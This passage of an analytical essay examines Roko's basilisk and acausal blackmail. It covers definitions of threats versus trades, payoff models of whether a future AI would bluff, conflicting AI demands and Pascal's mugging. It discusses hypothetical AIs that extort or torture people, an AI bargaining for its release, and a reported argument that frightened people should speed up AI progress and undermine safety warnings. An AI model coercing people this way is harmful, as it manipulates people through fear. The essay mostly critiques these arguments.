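Another approach accepts that some threats will be carried out and tries to make them less harmful. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about some harmless loss as much as it cares about what a threatener might otherwise attack, so that threateners aim at the harmless target instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models, with burning money as one of the threats. One of its prompts has a model replace the threat in a scenario with another that is just as burdensome for the threatener, while keeping any information about whether he might be bluffing. The method is for agents whose designers can adjust how they respond to threats, and a person who fears torture cannot make herself fear the burning of money equally.

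### Telling trade from blackmail

Yudkowsky's advice to accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail assumes that an agent can tell them apart. Five months after Roko's post, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who worked on decision theory, questioned this assumption in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. People usually compare an offer with a default in which the other party does nothing. Blackmail gives the target two options that are both worse for her than this default, while a trade can leave her better off.

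Nesov asked why the default, in which the threatener does nothing, should matter. Once someone has made a threat, he can no longer have done nothing, and the payoffs of the remaining options don't determine which impossible situation to compare them with. If the default were that someone's car gets blown up, leaving it intact would be a charitable gift. Nesov suspected that people just use "blackmail" for situations in which their instincts tell them not to cooperate. If so, the rule against giving in to blackmail relies mostly on those instincts to determine when it applies.

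His readers proposed several baselines. One was what the other party would do if he thought his target could not respond to incentives. By this standard, a man who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child is a blackmailer if he would otherwise have rescued the child for free, and a trader if he would have walked past. The reader who proposed this saw that it rewards people for becoming more callous, since their threats would then count as offers. Others preferred to use what the man ought to do as the baseline, which makes the classification depend on morality.

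A commenter on Samin's post suggested that a demand is a threat only if following through would leave the person making it worse off than if they had never made it. By this definition, a bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying is not making a threat. But neither is someone who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to spare yours, which one of Nesov's readers reasonably called blackmail.

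In a discussion in late 2024, Yudkowsky used a different test to separate extortion from trade. Both parties to a trade want the interaction to happen, whereas the target of extortion would rather it never had. He compared an agent who refuses threats to a rock, which nobody threatens because it cannot respond, and said that a rational agent should do at least as well as the rock. He also said that he and his colleagues had not written a paper on the nature of extortion, partly because so many of the problems were unsolved.

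Hard bargaining shows how much this test depends on the baseline. Armstrong illustrated this in another comic story about the Baron and the Countess, and *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) makes the same argument more briefly. In the story, the Countess owns one of a pair of sandals that belonged to the god Hermes. The Baron spends 19.98 silver pieces getting the other and vows not to sell it to her for less than 20. He would still profit at 19.99, so keeping his vow at that price would hurt him. The vow makes sense only as a way to get more money out of her, and she would prefer that he had not made it. His threat to publish their letters has the same features, yet most people would call the vow ordinary haggling. The Countess would rather he had never got involved if she could have bought the second sandal herself, but she is glad to deal with him if nobody else could have supplied it.

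Roko's original scenario is clearly a threat, since anyone would rather the AI had never considered them than be tortured by it. A milder AI might torture nobody but share its benefits only with those who had helped to create it. This is an offer of a reward for helping when compared with a world in which no such AI exists, but a threat to exclude people who refuse when compared with a world in which the AI treats everyone well.

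An AI could also change itself so that it harmed people by default, and then present sparing them as a favour. Samin answers that an agent should ignore anyone who has changed in this way to influence her. To apply this rule, she would have to know why the AI came to have its goals.

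## Could anyone today know which future AI to obey?

Roko's AI cannot send anyone a message, so people who want to obey it have to work out what it will do and what it wants. The second obstacle in Yudkowsky's 2014 statement is that humans know too little to do this. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth had the knowledge to set themselves up to be blackmailed, even if they were trying to.

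### Why the AI would rather bluff

Bensinger's point that a blackmailer would rather bluff than punish also appears in Yudkowsky's statement, which the Alignment Forum wiki quotes at length. Yudkowsky compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. A player would most like her opponent to believe that she will cooperate if and only if he does, so that he cooperates and she can defect. For the AI, defecting means torturing nobody. Two AIs that knew each other's reasoning very well and strongly wanted to cooperate might be able to rule out such cheating. A human has no reason to try, because success would only make the AI's threat credible to her.

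Manfred's payoffs, in which a person's help is worth 11 to the AI and punishing her costs it 1, can show how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of people who give in if the AI really is going to punish refusers, and *s* the share who give in if it is really going to spare everyone. Compared with sparing everyone, punishing refusers changes the AI's average payoff per person by

11(*r* − *s*) − (1 − *r*).

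If 30% of people give in out of fear whether or not the AI is bluffing, punishing the rest loses the AI 0.7 per person. If 90% do, it still loses 0.1. The AI benefits from punishing only if enough of the people who give in would have refused a bluff. For example, if 40% give in to a real threat (*r*) and 30% give in to a bluff (*s*), the AI gains 0.5 per person.

People who frighten themselves with the argument count equally towards *r* and *s*. According to the LessWrong post *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the site's moderators get a new user about once a month who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. One user, Horosphere, wrote that the basilisk would stop them from contributing to AI alignment even if they were able to. This suggests that the idea can affect what someone is willing to do. But Horosphere had no way to check what any future AI would do, so a bluff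 would have had the same effect.

When punishment uses very few resources, a small difference between *r* and *s* is enough to make it worthwhile. A reply in a LessWrong question thread whose title begins *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal* recalls an earlier argument on this point. Someone had asked whether a superintelligence could really push the probability that punishing him was worthwhile below something like 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, answered "Flatly: yes", because the AI would know that the person had no means of telling. Such confidence is hard to justify for a real human and a real AI. But if a person's choice doesn't depend at all on what the AI will do, *r* equals *s*, and punishing refusers leaves the AI worse off however few resources it uses.

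### What a human would have to prove

A commenter under Manfred's post illustrated this difficulty by reversing Newcomb's problem, so that a human fills the boxes according to her prediction and a superintelligence picks. In the original puzzle, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind because the predictor can foresee the agent's choice. If the human is only guessing, the superintelligence has no such reason and can take both boxes, since her guess would be the same either way.

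Manfred replied that the human doesn't have to simulate the superintelligence, only prove a fact about its decision theory. He was right that she could manage with less than a full simulation. *Acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that two agents can reach an agreement more efficiently by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other. If each simulates the other, each simulation must contain another, without end, but a proof can avoid this regress. The human's prediction doesn't have to be very accurate either. With the usual prizes, taking only box B is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

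However, a proof about an AI needs a formal description of that AI, which nobody today has. Even a proof that it would follow UDT would not show that it would punish refusers, because a UDT agent's policy depends on its goals, on the resources punishment would take and on how many people it expected to give in. The human would have to prove facts about all of these, and also that no other part of the system would later override the policy.

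Soares explains why a plausible guess cannot replace the proof. FDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem only because the contents depend on their choice. If someone fills box B without regard to what they will do, they take both. He applies this to a person deciding whether to release a powerful AI in the hope that it will give humanity half the universe in return. She doesn't understand its mind, puts the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50%, and releases it. An AI that was going to keep everything would have looked the same to her, and she would have released it too, so the AI gains nothing by keeping the bargain.

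The same reasoning applies to threats. If a person would obey an AI whether or not it would really punish her, her obedience gives it no reason to punish. Soares also thinks that anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build a friendly one instead. A person who could verify a threat could presumably do the same.

Horosphere, who had started the question thread, was not satisfied and wrote a follow-up that was online by late April 2026, a few months after the question. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it tortures people, and that the part that does is a short argument a human can follow. In the thread, Horosphere compared this to chess. Nobody can predict the moves of a top program, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen.

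A user called Interstice replied that people have a good theory of chess and long experience with it, but have neither for the decisions of superintelligences. The analogy is also too weak to support Horosphere's argument. Knowing that a chess program generally values its queen, we can't predict from that alone whether it will sacrifice the queen on move 30, just as we can't predict from an AI's general preference for existing whether it will spend resources torturing a particular person after it exists.

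The follow-up partly concedes this. Horosphere considers an AI that works through the argument for torture in a sealed-off part of its mind and then discards it, and replies that under a theory like FDT, if the AI can find a reason to discard the argument, the human was wrong to think it sound. To know that the argument is sound, then, a human would have to know that a far more intelligent mind will find no such reason, and being able to follow the argument is not enough to establish that.

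As a more rigorous test, one commenter on the follow-up proposed writing a program that reasons its way into being blackmailed and then checking each step. The program would need explicit reasons to believe in the blackmailer and to let the threat affect its choice. Horosphere gave two reasons for not having worked through specified possible worlds in this way. The first was that no single world would settle the matter, because what counts is how common each kind of world is. The second was a wish not to become "more deeply entangled".

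It would be even harder to know about a threatener in another universe. A commenter on *Is acausal extortion possible?* called the barriers to such knowledge "severe", since people do not know that other possible worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. This difficulty does not apply to Horosphere's AI, which would arise on Earth, perhaps within decades.

### AIs with conflicting demands

Someone who was sure that a future AI would punish people for disobeying it would still have to know what it wanted. Interstice imagined two possible AIs that hate each other. One tortures people who did not help create it, and the other tortures people who did help create the first. Both have the same kind of reason to make their threats, and anything a person does will disobey one of them.

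A third AI might punish anyone who gives in to blackmail, since giving in could encourage more of it. One participant in the question thread claimed to have already precommitted to opposing any agent that deliberately brings about what others least want, and anyone who supports such an agent. Horosphere asked whether this could lead to an endless hierarchy of enforcers, each punishing the level below, with a basilisk on every second level. The participant expected networks of cooperators to be stronger, because a general rule against such harm is simpler than the many particular reasons for inflicting it.

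Humans could also create such conflicts on purpose. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, an older LessWrong post, describes Rolf Nelson's idea that people could commit to building thousands of AIs that would simulate the hostile AI's situation and punish it if it tortured anyone. Another user objects that this would mean creating intelligent beings to punish them, which is what people blame the basilisk for.

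These examples resemble the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because believers could gain infinite happiness and would give up little if they were wrong. Critics answer that some other god might punish people for that belief. RationalWiki calls the basilisk "a futurist version of Pascal's wager". Bensinger disputes this label in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* because Roko was arguing against building the AI. The many-gods objection can still apply to people who are tempted to obey the AI.

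The comparison with Pascal's wager is imperfect because Pascal's reward was infinite. Any god with a probability above zero offers an infinite expected reward, so expected reward cannot be used to rank the gods. The harm from a basilisk may be enormous but is finite, so the probability of each AI matters.

Horosphere's main reply relies on this difference. Humans will build future AIs, on this planet, so people are not choosing blindly among all imaginable beings. Most goals also give an AI a reason to want to exist, and few give it a reason to punish people for helping it. The simplest version of the basilisk is also famous, which might make it a focal point, an option that people and AIs settle on without communicating because it stands out. Horosphere concludes that the symmetry "is broken" and that the threats need not cancel.

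Horosphere is right that the incentives from different possible AIs need not cancel exactly. But any reason an AI has to want to exist also applies to the rivals of whichever AI a person decides to help. As Interstice pointed out, making one AI more likely makes another less likely. An AI's fame among worried humans also has little influence on whether anyone builds it.

The two best-known versions of the basilisk make conflicting demands. Roko's AI wanted people to give more money to reducing existential risk. Horosphere's has no humane goals and simply wants to exist, and the follow-up concludes that a rational person who feared it would speed up AI progress. The follow-up also suggests that someone without technical skills could undermine efforts to warn others about superintelligence, which would work against the cause that Roko's AI punished people for neglecting.

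Horosphere expects the AIs to resolve such conflicts by cooperating acausally, since agents who are good at coordinating should not stay stuck in a contest that hurts them all. They might equally agree not to torture anyone. The follow-up grants that this is possible but raises the concern that the agreement would leave humans out, much as humans leave animals out of their own bargains. Nobody knows whether superintelligences would reach an agreement, or which one, so a person cannot use this reply to decide whom to obey.

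Another participant in the thread noted that the threat also depends on what other builders do. Someone might help build an extorting AI because she expects others to build it anyway and wants it to treat her well. But all these builders would first have to settle on an AI that extorts people, out of the many kinds they could build, even though nearly all of them dread that outcome.

### When a tiny difference decides

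A simple calculation shows what follows if the threats do not quite cancel. Let *a* be the chance of an AI that punishes a person for refusing, and *b* the chance of one that punishes her for yielding. Let *H* be the harm in either case and *c* the cost of yielding. Her expected loss is *aH* if she refuses and *c* + *bH* if she yields, so yielding is better only if

(*a* − *b*)*H* > *c*.

The figures below are purely illustrative and set *c* at 10.

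| *a* | *b* | *H* | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 million | 3 | 12 |
| 3 in a million | 2 in a million | 100 million | 300 | 210 |
| 2 in a million | 3 in a million | 100 million | 200 | 310 |

In the first two rows, *a* − *b* is one in a million. Refusing is better when the harm is 1 million, but yielding is better when it is 100 million. The third row swaps the two chances, and refusing is better again.

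If the harm is 100 million, the difference between *a* and *b* matters unless it is smaller than one in ten million. Nobody can estimate the goals of future AIs anywhere near that precisely, so nobody can show that the threats cancel or say with any confidence which chance is larger.

It is easy to overlook *b*, the chance that obedience would bring a punishment of its own. The follow-up asks how someone would feel after assigning the basilisk a probability of 0.1% and then ignoring it. That 0.1% is a guess about *a* and doesn't account for *b*. If *a* − *b* were 0.1%, yielding would be better for any harm above 10,000, and the basilisk would be an ordinary risk, like a dangerous road.

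If *a* − *b* is positive but minute, yielding can still have the higher expected utility if the imagined torture is bad enough. If the difference is one in a trillion, *H* only has to exceed 10 trillion, and one can always imagine a worse torture. Pascal's mugging has the same structure. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can make up for that doubt by promising more.

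One participant in the question thread answered that Pascal forgets a third possibility, that the mugger has magical powers and will torture him for paying. On this view, Pascal should think this at least as likely as the promised reward, so it cancels the reward out. Another participant thought it was crazy to single out any of the countless unlikely possibilities, and equally crazy to guess at a probability distribution over all of them.

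Horosphere denies that the basilisk is a Pascal's mugging, because people have real reasons to expect a superintelligence and none to expect a magical mugger. This distinction is fair if the threat has an appreciable chance of being real. But the follow-up ends by claiming that, for someone who is being tortured, nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture. That claim lets the size of the harm outweigh any doubt about its probability, which is the same reasoning that Pascal's mugging relies on. A commenter on the follow-up replied that suffering should override everything else only if it is both extreme enough and likely enough.

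The follow-up also suggests that an AI could use fewer resources by carrying out the torture only in a small, randomly chosen fraction of universes. If it did so in one universe in a million, the resources it expected to use and the target's chance of being tortured would both fall by a factor of a million. The AI would then have to threaten something a million times worse to frighten her as much, so the threat would depend even more on an enormous *H*.

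The calculation also treats *a* as fixed, but a policy of refusal lowers *a* for any AI that threatens only people it expects to give in. Multiplying a fixed *a* by a huge *H* makes sense only for an AI that would behave the same way whatever her policy.

### An AI that punishes whatever the incentives

An AI might punish refusers because its goals include revenge, or because its builders designed it to. It would want the punishment for its own sake, so a refusal policy could not deter it, and it would punish even though it was too late to change anyone's choice. The only thing left to consider is how (*a* − *b*)*H* compares with *c*.

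Most hostile AIs would not enter into that comparison. A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* noted that a powerful AI with cruel values could torture people without any acausal motive. The commenter also took the most common view to be that an AI is more likely to kill people than to torture them. If an AI treats everyone alike, helping it brings no protection. A person has a reason to obey it only if it spares those who helped and she knows this in advance.

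*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to show, without assuming any blackmail, that such a scenario is likely. The reader asks herself whether to do everything she can to create simulated people who face this same question and suffer horribly if they answer no. If others have already answered yes, she may be one of their simulations. The post compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 has considered the question. Under the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all considering it. If she reasons as though she were a randomly chosen observer, she is 10,000 times more likely to be considering the question under the second hypothesis than under the first.

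This ratio does not make the second hypothesis probable. If its odds were one in a billion beforehand, they are now one in 100,000. The post's author also doubted the method, because on another way of counting, exactly one observer is her under either hypothesis, so the evidence favours neither.

Even if the method is sound, she can't use it to decide how to answer. One commenter objected that people can imagine any number of beings that might resurrect and punish them for pursuing the wrong goal, with "no particular way to know which god to bet on". The simulators could just as well be punishing people who answer yes. They too would fill the universe with observers considering the question, so the same factor of 10,000 would favour that hypothesis.
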